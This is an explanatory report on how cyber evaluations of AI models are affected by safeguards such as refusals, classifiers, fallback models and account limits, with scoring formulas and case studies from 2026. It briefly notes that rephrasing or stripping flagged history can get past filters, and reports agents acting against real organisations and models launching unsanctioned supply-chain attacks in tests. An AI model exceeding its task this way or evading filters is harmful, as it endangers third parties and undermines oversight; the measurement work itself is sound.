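# Measuring an AI model's cyber capability: underlying ability, public API access and the effect of safeguards

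## What a cyber evaluation measures and what a public API adds to the model

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Governments and AI developers run these tests to judge how much a model could help an attacker, and the result can depend heavily on whether the developer's safeguards are active during the test. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it noted in the accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards active, as in public deployment. Ordinary customers can use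 OpenAI's models only with such safeguards active, and may get a very different result from the same task.

### Weights, API and agent

A language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turn input text into output text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the only restraints are those trained into it. Customers of the strongest commercial models do not have the weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The servers send back the answers, and the developer can inspect, delay or stop any request or answer.

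On its own, a model only produces text. For a cyber test, the tester turns it into an agent by adding a program called a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, feeds back what the tools print, and repeats this until the model finishes or the budget runs out. Testers measure the budget in hours, money or tokens, which are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

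AISI has tracked cyber capability since 2023, moving from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag challenges and then to multi-step simulated attacks. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a security exercise in which the model must retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a target system. The format comes from human competitions and covers skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Scoring is automatic, so results are easy to track over time. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI reported CTF scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. But each puzzle was designed to have a solution, and there may be no way to break into a real system.

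An exploit benchmark starts from vulnerabilities, or flaws, in real software. An exploit is code that lets an attacker use such a flaw. ExploitBench, which Fortune (2026) describes as OpenAI's own benchmark, contains 20 high-severity vulnerabilities. According to the security vendor MindFort, they are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the agent has to achieve arbitrary code execution against real Chrome builds. This means making the browser run code of the attacker's choosing, so crashing it is not enough.

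A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the agent must carry out a whole attack. On Zero Energy, the range in the December test, the models started from a Linux machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's Windows domains. To succeed, they had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's built-in Administrator account, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so a tester can also record how far a failed run got.

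Some test programmes combine several forms of test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular used short, tightly scoped tasks, complete attack workflows, and a search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In all three, a run passes only if the attack works, so a refusal and a failed attempt can both score zero.

### The layers between the weights and the user

OpenAI, for example, applies additional automated safeguards to models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, according to *Cybersecurity checks* in its API documentation. The ratings come from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties precautions to a model's measured risks. A High model can develop working remote exploits for zero-days (vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about) in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial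 plants. A Critical model can develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

The innermost layer is model-level refusal, where the model declines a request because of its training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that would enable clear cyber abuse, or to answer them in a safe form, while staying helpful for teaching and defence. This behaviour is in the model's weights, so it remains when the developer removes every outside filter. OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that a model is trained to refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using its own set of prompts, and they do not measure how often either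 model refuses a legitimate tester who asks openly.

Even this layer differs between users, so the same weights can produce an answer for one customer and a refusal for another. OpenAI has trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, covering a broader range of dual-use requests (those that serve both defence and attack).

System-level safeguards are classifiers and rules around the model that block, reroute or flag requests and answers. A cyber classifier is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as risky cyber activity or not. It can check a request before the main model has replied, and a reply before the user has received all of it. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and the API that an extra automated check may delay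 a response, and that the product may not return the content if it cannot do so safely. In a GPT-5 guide that mainly concerns biology and chemistry, OpenAI says it holds back a streamed answer while the check runs, and the user receives no tokens if the check fails.

The API documentation for cybersecurity is narrower on this point. It describes blocks on single requests only for organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI keeps of a customer's traffic. Their requests may return the error code `cyber_policy`, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. If a tester's agent then simply waits for the model's next instruction, the run would stop halfway through an attack. The general help article allows for content to be withheld from API users without limiting this to organisations with zero data retention. Neither page is necessarily a full list of what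 can happen to a request.

Fallback is milder than blocking because the system sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI listed this in 2025 among its possible responses to unsafe activity. An earlier version of its help article, from the time of GPT-5.6, let the user choose between waiting for additional checks and retrying with a faster model that might handle complex requests less well. OpenAI displayed the retry option in the notice itself. Fallback complicates measurement because the user still gets an answer, and a tester who doesn't record which model produced it will attribute the weaker model's failures to the stronger model.

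At the outermost layer, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an account's access to the model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and every later request then returns the `cyber_policy` error. The documentation mentions a seven-day period and an appeal for customers who need access back sooner. If a company sends a separate safety identifier for each end user, OpenAI may revoke access for one person only, after human review and warnings. The whole organisation may lose access if the company sends no identifiers.

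A benchmark that sends 200 attack tasks from one account looks like a sustained attack. If the account reaches the blocking threshold at task 80, the remaining 120 fail regardless of their content, so the score depends on the order of the tasks. It may also depend on the product, since OpenAI's safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, and on whether the company has approved the project for trusted access, which relaxes cyber safeguards for vetted users. "Public access" therefore covers several sets of conditions, and a score obtained under one may not hold under another.

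### Underlying and exposed capability

Underlying capability, U(m, t, e), is the probability that model m completes task t under conditions e when no safeguard intervenes. The conditions are the tools, prompts, budget and number of attempts. Exposed capability, X(m, t, e, a), is the probability that a user with access type a gets a completed task from the same model under the same conditions, with safeguards in place. X will normally be no larger than U, because blocks, refusals and fallback withhold or weaken answers.

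A safeguards-off test is an evaluation with the system-level cyber safeguards disabled. Its result comes close to U, the underlying capability, but may fall short because the model itself may still refuse some tasks. The size of the shortfall depends on how often the model refuses.

The choice of tools, prompts, budget and attempts, which testers call elicitation (e), changes the score even when no safeguards are in place. Carter Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise. According to Help Net Security, AISI accepted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all have improved its December result. AISI therefore wanted readers to take its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted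 in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That floor applies to the network AISI built, which had no human defenders, but not to better-guarded networks.

The number of attempts alone can change how capable a model appears. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI test in which GPT-5.5 completed the full attack on The Last Ones, a cyber range, in 2 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, which is a rough estimate from so few runs, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% is more relevant to an attacker who can retry without getting caught, and the 20% to one who gets a single try. Published results use both conventions. Irregular reports an average success rate for one of its test suites and, for another,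 the number of tasks that the model solved at least once.

A model's underlying capability has a definite value only once the tester has stated the conditions. Defining it as the best result under any elicitation does not work well. Nobody can try every scaffold and prompt, so the best result would stay unknown, and with unlimited attempts even a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would count as able. Because a safeguards-off score depends on the tester's conditions, it is not an upper limit on what the public can achieve. A skilled user with a better scaffold may achieve more through the API, on tasks that the safeguards let through, than the tester achieved without safeguards.

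### Propensity and safeguard strength

Both quantities are separate from a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. Capability tests mostly leave propensity out by design. For example, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack vulnerable networks in several stages, but only after explicitly directing the model to do so and giving it network access. CSIS makes the distinction using misalignment, a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intend. A model that obediently helps a malicious user may be dangerous without being misaligned, and a misaligned model may lack the skill to do much harm.

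A single test can still reveal both capability and propensity. On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. It found that some agents, whose task was to solve a security challenge, had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure capability, but it also observed propensity under that configuration. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the configuration is not commercially available.

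AISI has since measured propensity itself. In simulations it published on 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers the target relies on, more often than previous OpenAI models. The increase may partly reflect greater ability, because a model that cannot carry out such an attack will score zero whatever its propensity.

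Safeguard strength is a separate measure of how well the blocks hold when somebody tries to get past them, and it is naturally measured by the effort required. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. How much safeguard strength reduces exposed capability therefore depends on the user's persistence. Someone who gives up at the first refusal gets little, while someone with an identical account who spends hours finding a jailbreak may come close to the model's underlying capability.

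### Two cases

If a model could write a working exploit for a certain flaw but refuses when the user asks, its exposed capability on that request is zero, but its underlying capability is still high because the refusal counts as a safeguard. Switching off the classifiers does not remove this refusal, which comes from the model's weights. The tester therefore has to infer the ability from cases where the same model complies, perhaps after a clearer statement of authorisation or under a less restrictive account. A higher refusal rate does not imply less skill. Fortune reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench and was also more likely to refuse inappropriate requests.

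Suppose the model complies with a request but produces an exploit that does not run. The completion rate, which is the share of requests that a model answers rather than refuses, counts this as a success, while an exploit benchmark counts it as a failure. The benchmark is the better measure of both quantities here, because the user gained nothing usable and no safeguard blocked the request. The failure still depends on how the model's capability was elicited. A model that wrote the code in a single reply might have fixed it if the agent had been able to run the code, return the error message and ask again.

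Code can also be broken because a safeguard intervened rather than because the model lacks skill. OpenAI trains its models to refuse "or safely respond", and a safe response to a request for an exploit may be an outline that omits the working part. A fallback model may also have written the code in place of the model being tested. In both cases the user sees neither a refusal nor an error, and the failure reflects only exposed capability. To distinguish these cases from an ordinary mistake, the tester needs the full transcript and a record of which model answered.

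## How blocked requests change a score

An agent working on a cyber task may send hundreds of requests, and a safeguard can block any of them. The effect on the score depends on when the block occurs and how the tester's software handles it.

### One task from first request to score

Suppose an agent has to read a flag from a vulnerable web server. A harness is the program that hands out tasks, runs the agent and scores the outcome. Its first request contains the instructions and a list of tools. If a classifier flags those instructions, the run ends before the agent has run a command. On Anthropic's API, the harness then receives a reply that looks ordinary but is empty. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the reply carries HTTP status 200, the code for success. To detect the block, the harness has to check the reply's fields, where `stop_reason`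 is "refusal" and `stop_details` also marks the refusal and usually names the policy area.

If the first request passes, the agent scans the server and downloads some files, and the harness adds their contents to the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on two of the company's models check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. An old exploit in the server's source code could therefore trigger a block and stop an agent that has only been reading so far.

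Next the agent starts to write its own exploit, and the block cuts off its reply halfway through. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that a tool call cut off this way is not valid JSON, the data format that carries the call. A harness may log that as a formatting mistake by the model. If the harness resends the same conversation, it will usually get another refusal, because the flagged content is still in the history. The agent can use up its remaining budget this way, and the log will show that it ran out of turns.

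With fallback switched on, the run continues after a blocked request, but on a weaker model. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's API normally sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so a single flag at request 12 can mean that the weaker model does most of the run. Work may also be lost, because the fallback model continues from the text already written in a streamed reply but starts without the partial answer in a non-streamed one. Even a check that ends in approval can lower the score, since a harness with a two-hour limit counts the waiting time.

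A block is harder to notice when it affects a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for one part of the job. Anthropic's fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so each subagent needs its own. Without one, a blocked subagent that was sent to examine a login page may return an empty report, and the main agent then continues as though there were nothing to find. The main transcript shows no refusal, so the block looks like a vulnerability the model missed.

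If a block keeps the agent from submitting the flag, the scorer records a zero. Most harnesses treat a block as a failure because the scoring rule depends only on the end state and allows two outcomes. Monitoring that counts error codes misses a block returned with status 200. Anthropic's batch service, which processes requests in bulk, gives a refused item the result type "succeeded".

The zero is correct as a measure of exposed capability, but it may understate underlying capability.

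### Bounds for single-shot tasks

In the simplest case, each task consists of one request, so a block affects only one task. Suppose a model attempts 100 such tasks. It solves 30 and fails 45, and safeguards block the other 25. Its score is 30%, but its success rate on the 75 unblocked tasks is 30/75, or 40%.

To find the rate without blocks, let s be the share of tasks solved, b the share blocked, and q the share of the blocked tasks that the model would have solved if no safeguard had intervened. Underlying capability on this set of tasks is then

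U = s + b × q.

Nobody has observed q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. U therefore lies between s and s + b, here between 30% and 55%.

These bounds hold only if the model could also solve every solved task without safeguards, and if all 45 failures were due to a lack of skill. The second condition is less likely to hold. If the model gave deliberately vague answers to five of the 45 tasks, those five belong with the blocked tasks and the upper bound rises to 60%. Chance also shifts both bounds a little, because a model that solves a task on one attempt may fail it on another.

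The 40% is a correct estimate of U only if q is also 40%, meaning the blocked tasks are as easy for the model as the rest. But classifiers respond to signs of attack, and a task that calls for a full exploit probably shows more of these signs than one that asks the model to decode a string. If the blocked tasks are harder and q is 20%, U is 35%.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction in agentic tests. An agent that gets lost while exploring a server may never write anything a classifier would flag, whereas one that finds the flaw goes on to write an exploit and gets blocked. The blocked runs are then the ones that were more likely to succeed. If q were 80%, again as an illustration, U would be 50%.

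The width of the bounds can differ from test to test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports tests of an Anthropic model in which two older models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, took over flagged requests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, this fallback affected 23 of 267 tasks, and counting them as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, it affected 195 of 262 tasks, and counting them as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

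These percentages imply that Fable 5.1 solved 211 Terminal-Bench tasks and 28 SRE Bench tasks without help. If it could have solved or failed each fallback task, its own rate lies between 79% and 88% on Terminal-Bench, which is a usable result, and between 11% and 85% on SRE Bench, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

The unflagged tasks may not be representative of the whole benchmark. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks that no classifier flagged (42%), while 32 of the 195 fallback tasks were solved (16%). Harder tasks or weaker fallback models could explain the gap, and Vals AI's figures don't show how much each contributed. The 42% is therefore no more reliable as an estimate of Fable 5.1's ability on the full benchmark than the 40% was in the illustration.

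### Compounding over a long run

In an agentic task, one blocked request can end the whole run, so the chance of losing a run grows with the number of requests. Suppose each request has a 2% chance of being blocked, blocks are independent, and any block ends the run. The probability that a run of 100 requests has no blocks is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the model would succeed in 60% of runs without safeguards, and the unblocked runs are typical of all runs, the measured success rate is 0.60 × 0.13, or about 8%.

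The next table repeats the calculation for other run lengths. The block rate and the 60% are still invented, but the last length, 257 model calls, is the average for successful GPT-5.5 runs in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026).

| Requests in a run | Runs that escape every block | Measured success (60% without blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 49% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |
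| 257 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Testing with safeguards on therefore tends to make a model look worst at long tasks, even if it is equally good at short and long ones. A reader who does not know about the blocks might conclude that the model loses track of the task in long attacks.

A tester can in principle reverse the calculation by dividing the measured 8% by the 13% of runs that survived, but too few runs are left for a precise estimate. Out of 100 runs, about 13 survive and 8 succeed, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 36% to 82% for the success rate among surviving runs.

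The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Requests in one run share a history, so whatever triggered the first flag is still there at the next check. OpenAI says that extra checks in its API and Codex can depend on an account's recent activity as well as on the request, so separate runs can affect each other. Blocks also cluster at certain points in a run. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, which tested the model on biology tasks, found that most refusals came almost immediately on biosecurity benchmarks but later on its other benchmarks.

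Clustering of blocks changes the result a great deal, even when the average block rate stays at 2%. Suppose half the runs concern sensitive material and face a 3.6% risk of a block on each request, while the other half face a 0.4% risk. About 35% of all runs survive, and the measured rate is 21%. In a more extreme case, classifiers flag every request in 2% of the runs and none in the rest, so 98% survive and the measured rate is 59%. These figures are also illustrations, but they show that to correct a score, the tester needs to know how the blocks are spread over the runs as well as the average block rate per request.

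Retries add another unknown, the chance that a repeated request is blocked again. Bricken and colleagues say that resubmitting the same request triggers the block again. If nine out of ten retries failed (an invented figure), one retry would cut the risk per request only from 2% to 1.8%, and the measured success rate would still be about 10%. If each retry instead had an independent 2% chance of being blocked, the risk would fall to 0.04%, about 96% of runs would survive, and the measured rate would recover to 58%. Retries also send more flagged traffic from the same account, which may trigger an account limit sooner.

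A harness could instead rephrase the request or remove the flagged passage from the history. This will save more runs, but the score will then also reflect the tester's skill in getting past the filter, so another tester with the same model may not get the same score.

### The fallback formula

When a weaker model answers the flagged requests, the score is a weighted mix. Let f be the share of tasks flagged, A the strong model's success rate on the unflagged tasks, and W the weaker model's success rate on the flagged ones. The score is

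(1 − f) × A + f × W.

On SRE Bench, 74% of tasks were flagged (f). The success rate was 42% on the unflagged tasks (A), and the weaker model's rate was 16% on the flagged ones (W), which gives the overall score of 22.9% that Vals AI published. The weaker model's score on the whole benchmark is not a reliable substitute for W, because the flagged tasks may be harder than average.

Underlying capability on the full set is (1 − f) × A + f × Q, where Q is the strong model's success rate on the flagged tasks. Subtracting the score with fallback from this gives f × (Q − W), so fallback lowers the score by the share of tasks flagged multiplied by the strong model's advantage on those tasks. If the two models are about equally good at them, the score hardly changes, however often the classifier flags a task.

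If everything is flagged, f is 1 and the score is the weaker model's. ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, comes close to this case. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's classifiers block its tasks. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scores 79% to 88% on the benchmark, while Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, scores 84% to 93%. A tester who used fallback would publish a respectable score under Fable 5's name that actually came from Opus 4.8.

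The formula assumes that one model handles each task from start to finish. If the switch to the weaker model happens mid-run, W describes both models together. The weaker model may benefit from the work already done, or it may be left with a plan it cannot carry out.

Readers can also use the formula to check published figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in The Batch, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, and the composite rate was 22.0%. These rates are consistent only if Opus 4.8 took over in about 15% of the tasks. The article says that about 35% of tasks were refused, so the percentages probably do not all refer to the same set of tasks.

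### Comparisons between models

Safeguards differ between models, and this alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A would solve 60% of the tasks without safeguards and model B would solve 50%. If A's safeguards block 30% of the tasks and B's block 5%, and easy and hard tasks are equally likely to be blocked, A scores 42% and B scores 47.5%. B would then be more useful to an ordinary customer, even though A is more capable.

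The choice of scoring rule can have the same effect. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% on the same questions and ranked 94th.

Testers have not settled on one rule, and Vals AI published scores under both. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a combined index, included the fallback answers and placed Fable 5 first with 64.9. It recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks, while Anthropic reported it in under 5% of sessions. Both percentages can be right because ordinary sessions contain fewer difficult science questions than a benchmark does. But a developer's average across all customers is a poor guide to how often a cyber benchmark will trigger the filters.

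Comparing models only on tasks that no safeguard affected avoids part of the problem. On the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that Fable 5 completed alone, it scored 22.8%, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. But Fable 5's classifiers determined which tasks remained, so the comparison understates Fable 5's ability if the removed tasks were the ones it does best on.

The harness also affects how often a model refuses. On one biology benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. With Opus 5, the order was mostly reversed. There is no general correction for this, so a test of two models in different harnesses may mostly measure which combination of model and harness triggers the filter. These results are from biology, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in cyber tests.

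### Trends over time

A provider can retune a classifier at any time without changing the model's weights. A chart of public scores then shows a jump in exposed capability, even though the model's underlying capability is unchanged.

Something like this seems to have happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that a new cyber classifier blocks a particular attack technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. The training company Mercor then repeated its tests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new release scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points below the June version.

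The pattern of losses is consistent with blocked requests being the cause. Scores for debugging from the logs and telemetry of running systems fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while scores on integration tasks fell only 2 points and those on professional-services work in a separate benchmark barely changed. The size of the loss is more surprising. Opus 4.8, which took over the blocked requests, scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below the original Fable 5. By the fallback formula, a 10-point drop would mean that about half the tasks went to Opus 4.8, if those tasks were typical. More likely, Fable 5 had a particularly large lead on the flagged tasks, or switching models in the middle of a run lowered scores further. Mercor also found that the new release used about 6% fewer tokens in the professional-services test, so something besides the classifier may also have changed.

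Developers can also loosen filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained a classifier after launch to flag far fewer harmless biology requests. The model could then score higher on a later biology test even if its underlying ability had not changed.

New fallback models also affect the trend in scores between model versions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 80.52% for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the only fallback. Three months later, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02%, with the stronger Opus 5 also available as a fallback. The score rose by 4.5 points, but tasks handled by fallback models contributed 6 points to the newer score. The two totals are not enough to tell how much of the gain came from Fable 5.1 itself. Retesting Fable 5 on the same day as Fable 5.1, with the same fallbacks, would at least remove the effect of changing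 the fallbacks.

### What a run log must record

To apply any of these corrections, a tester has to know what happened to each request. The tester needs to log five kinds of event separately, because they have different causes and must be treated differently.

| Event | How it may appear | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Text that declines, or a stop reason of "refusal" | The full reply and the request that led to it |
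| Classifier block | "Refusal" with a category such as "cyber", or the error `cyber_policy` | The category, the request number, and whether output had begun |
| Fallback | A normal answer from another model | The model that answered each request, and the first switch |
| Account limit | `cyber_policy` on every request after a certain point | The start time and every task affected |
| Service error | A rate limit, an overload or a server fault | The error code and the number of retries |

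A classifier block and a refusal by the model are easy to confuse on Anthropic's API because they share one stop reason and differ only in the category. The category can be empty, in which case the log should record the cause as unknown. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, uses a different label, "content_filter", when the requested model and all its fallbacks decline. A team that combines logs from two harnesses has to convert them to the same labels first.

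Fallback to a weaker model can leave even fewer traces. When an earlier flag sends a request straight to the weaker model, Anthropic's reply doesn't mark the switch, because no model declined that request, but the usage record still lists the model that served it. When OpenAI first rerouted suspicious Codex traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, the API request logs named the responding model, but only an early test version of the command-line program displayed a notice, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. A tester who saved only the screen output could have missed the change.

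OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error can mean either that one request was blocked or that the account has been limited. Sending a harmless request straight afterwards can help the tester tell which, because that request will also fail if the account is limited. Once access is back, the tester should repeat the tasks lost to an account limit and report both the original and repeat results.

Service errors should be counted separately from safety refusals. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target*, initially counted overload errors as refusals before recognizing the mistake. If a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's API and the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so a shortage of computing capacity can look like a decision to block. The API fills in the `recommended_model` field when this happens, so the harness should save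 the whole response, not just the stop reason.

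## The same model tested with safeguards on and off

A tester who sees only blocked runs can put bounds on a model's underlying capability, but cannot tell how many of the blocked tasks the model would have solved. Finding out requires running the same tasks again without safeguards. Three sets of results from 2026 allow this comparison, at least in part. The first comes from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark. The second comes from Anthropic, which released one set of weights as two products. The third comes from OpenAI, which measured how often its models answer advanced attack requests under different kinds of access.

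### ExploitGym with and without OpenAI's filters

Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym to test whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks use real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch that fixed it. To succeed, it must run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a hidden flag.

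To succeed, an agent must capture the flag by exploiting the flaw it was given. Agents often got in through a different flaw, so a second AI agent reads the record of each run and decides whether the exploit used the intended one. This rule widens the gap between the two best models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted.

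Each agent had two hours and a single attempt per task. The team also switched off protections in the target software, such as the random placement of programs in memory, so the main scores measure ability against weakened targets. These protections are separate from the AI model's safeguards, which stop the model from helping with an attack. When the team reran the solved tasks with standard protections on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

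Wang and colleagues wanted to measure raw capability without distortion from safety filters, so they worked under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which switch off filters for approved security research. Neither programme affects filters on other companies' models, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.1. These two models had only 12 and 4 successes, and any filters their providers apply may have contributed to the low counts.

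The team also ran the benchmark on GPT-5.5 with default prompting and OpenAI's default filters turned back on. The filters blocked every exploit attempt. In 88.2% of cases, they stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, the agent completed an average of 4.4 requests before the filters stopped it, compared with about 257 in a successful run without filters. It was still examining the target and had made no progress towards an exploit.

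A tester with only the filtered result could have learned almost nothing about the model's underlying capability. All tasks were blocked and none were solved, so by the bounds for blocked tasks, that capability could lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. The unfiltered run showed that GPT-5.5 could solve 13.4% of these tasks within two hours.

The blocks also came much earlier than they would if every request had the same small chance of being blocked. Most runs ended at the start, so shorter tasks would not have helped much. The task description, which presents a flaw and asks for an exploit, was apparently enough to trigger the filters.

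This comparison covers one model, one prompting style and the filters OpenAI used in spring 2026. The zero result shows what a user gets by asking plainly, not how strong the safeguards are.

#### Refusals and other failures without filters

Some refusals remained after the filters were gone. GPT-5.4 declined to continue with 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 declined 23.

These refusals leave some uncertainty about underlying capability, even in a safeguards-off test. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks. If it could also have solved all 36 that it declined, the total would be 90, so its underlying capability under these conditions lies between 6% and 10%. For GLM-5.1 the range is 0.4% to 3%. That difference is small in percentage points but large relative to the model's score, because GLM-5.1 declined almost six times as many tasks as it solved. The team gave refusal counts only for these two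 models, so readers cannot calculate a range for GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview.

Other failures are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 also spent less time per task, an average of 14 minutes compared with 67. In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging that the flaw could not be exploited. Stopping early is not a refusal, but like a refusal, it makes a low score weak evidence of what the model could do if it kept going.

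The time limit affected the strongest models too. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When the team gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it was still finding new exploits well after the two-hour mark. The benchmark probably contains some flaws that nobody can exploit, since not every task has a known working exploit. All the models together, including the six-hour runs, solved 239 of the 898 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 120, which is about 13% of the benchmark but about half of the tasks that any agent is known to have solved.

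The academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments, though the paper also has co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic collaborated on the Mythos Preview runs, and a Claude model was the only judge of whether those exploits used the intended flaw. When checked against human experts, the Claude judge was wrong on 2 of 58 runs, both times because it accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. The count of 157 may therefore be slightly too high, but such errors could not explain the difference between 120 successes and none for GPT-5.5.

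### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as two configurations of one model. They have the same weights, so any difference between them on a fixed test comes from the safeguards or from chance. Fable 5 is for general use. At launch, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software.

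Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 contains no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with safeguards off and concluded that Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks is "nearly identical to Opus 4.8", the older model that takes over flagged requests. The published scores are those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
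|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: mean steps completed, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 | 5.19 steps |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| OSS-Fuzz: able to write to the target's memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| CyberGym: known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

ExploitBench divides an attack on V8 into 16 steps, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choice. Anthropic used the version by S. Lee and D. Brumley, which has 41 vulnerabilities. OpenAI uses its own implementation, and Fortune reported a count of 20 vulnerabilities in its coverage of OpenAI's tests. The two companies' scores may therefore not be comparable.

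In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes and must build a full exploit for the browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's outer sandbox. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test built on Google's project of the same name, the model must find a new flaw in up-to-date software and start turning it into an exploit. In CyberGym, the model only has to trigger a flaw that somebody has already described.

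#### Why Fable 5 should score like Opus 4.8

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On ExploitBench, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

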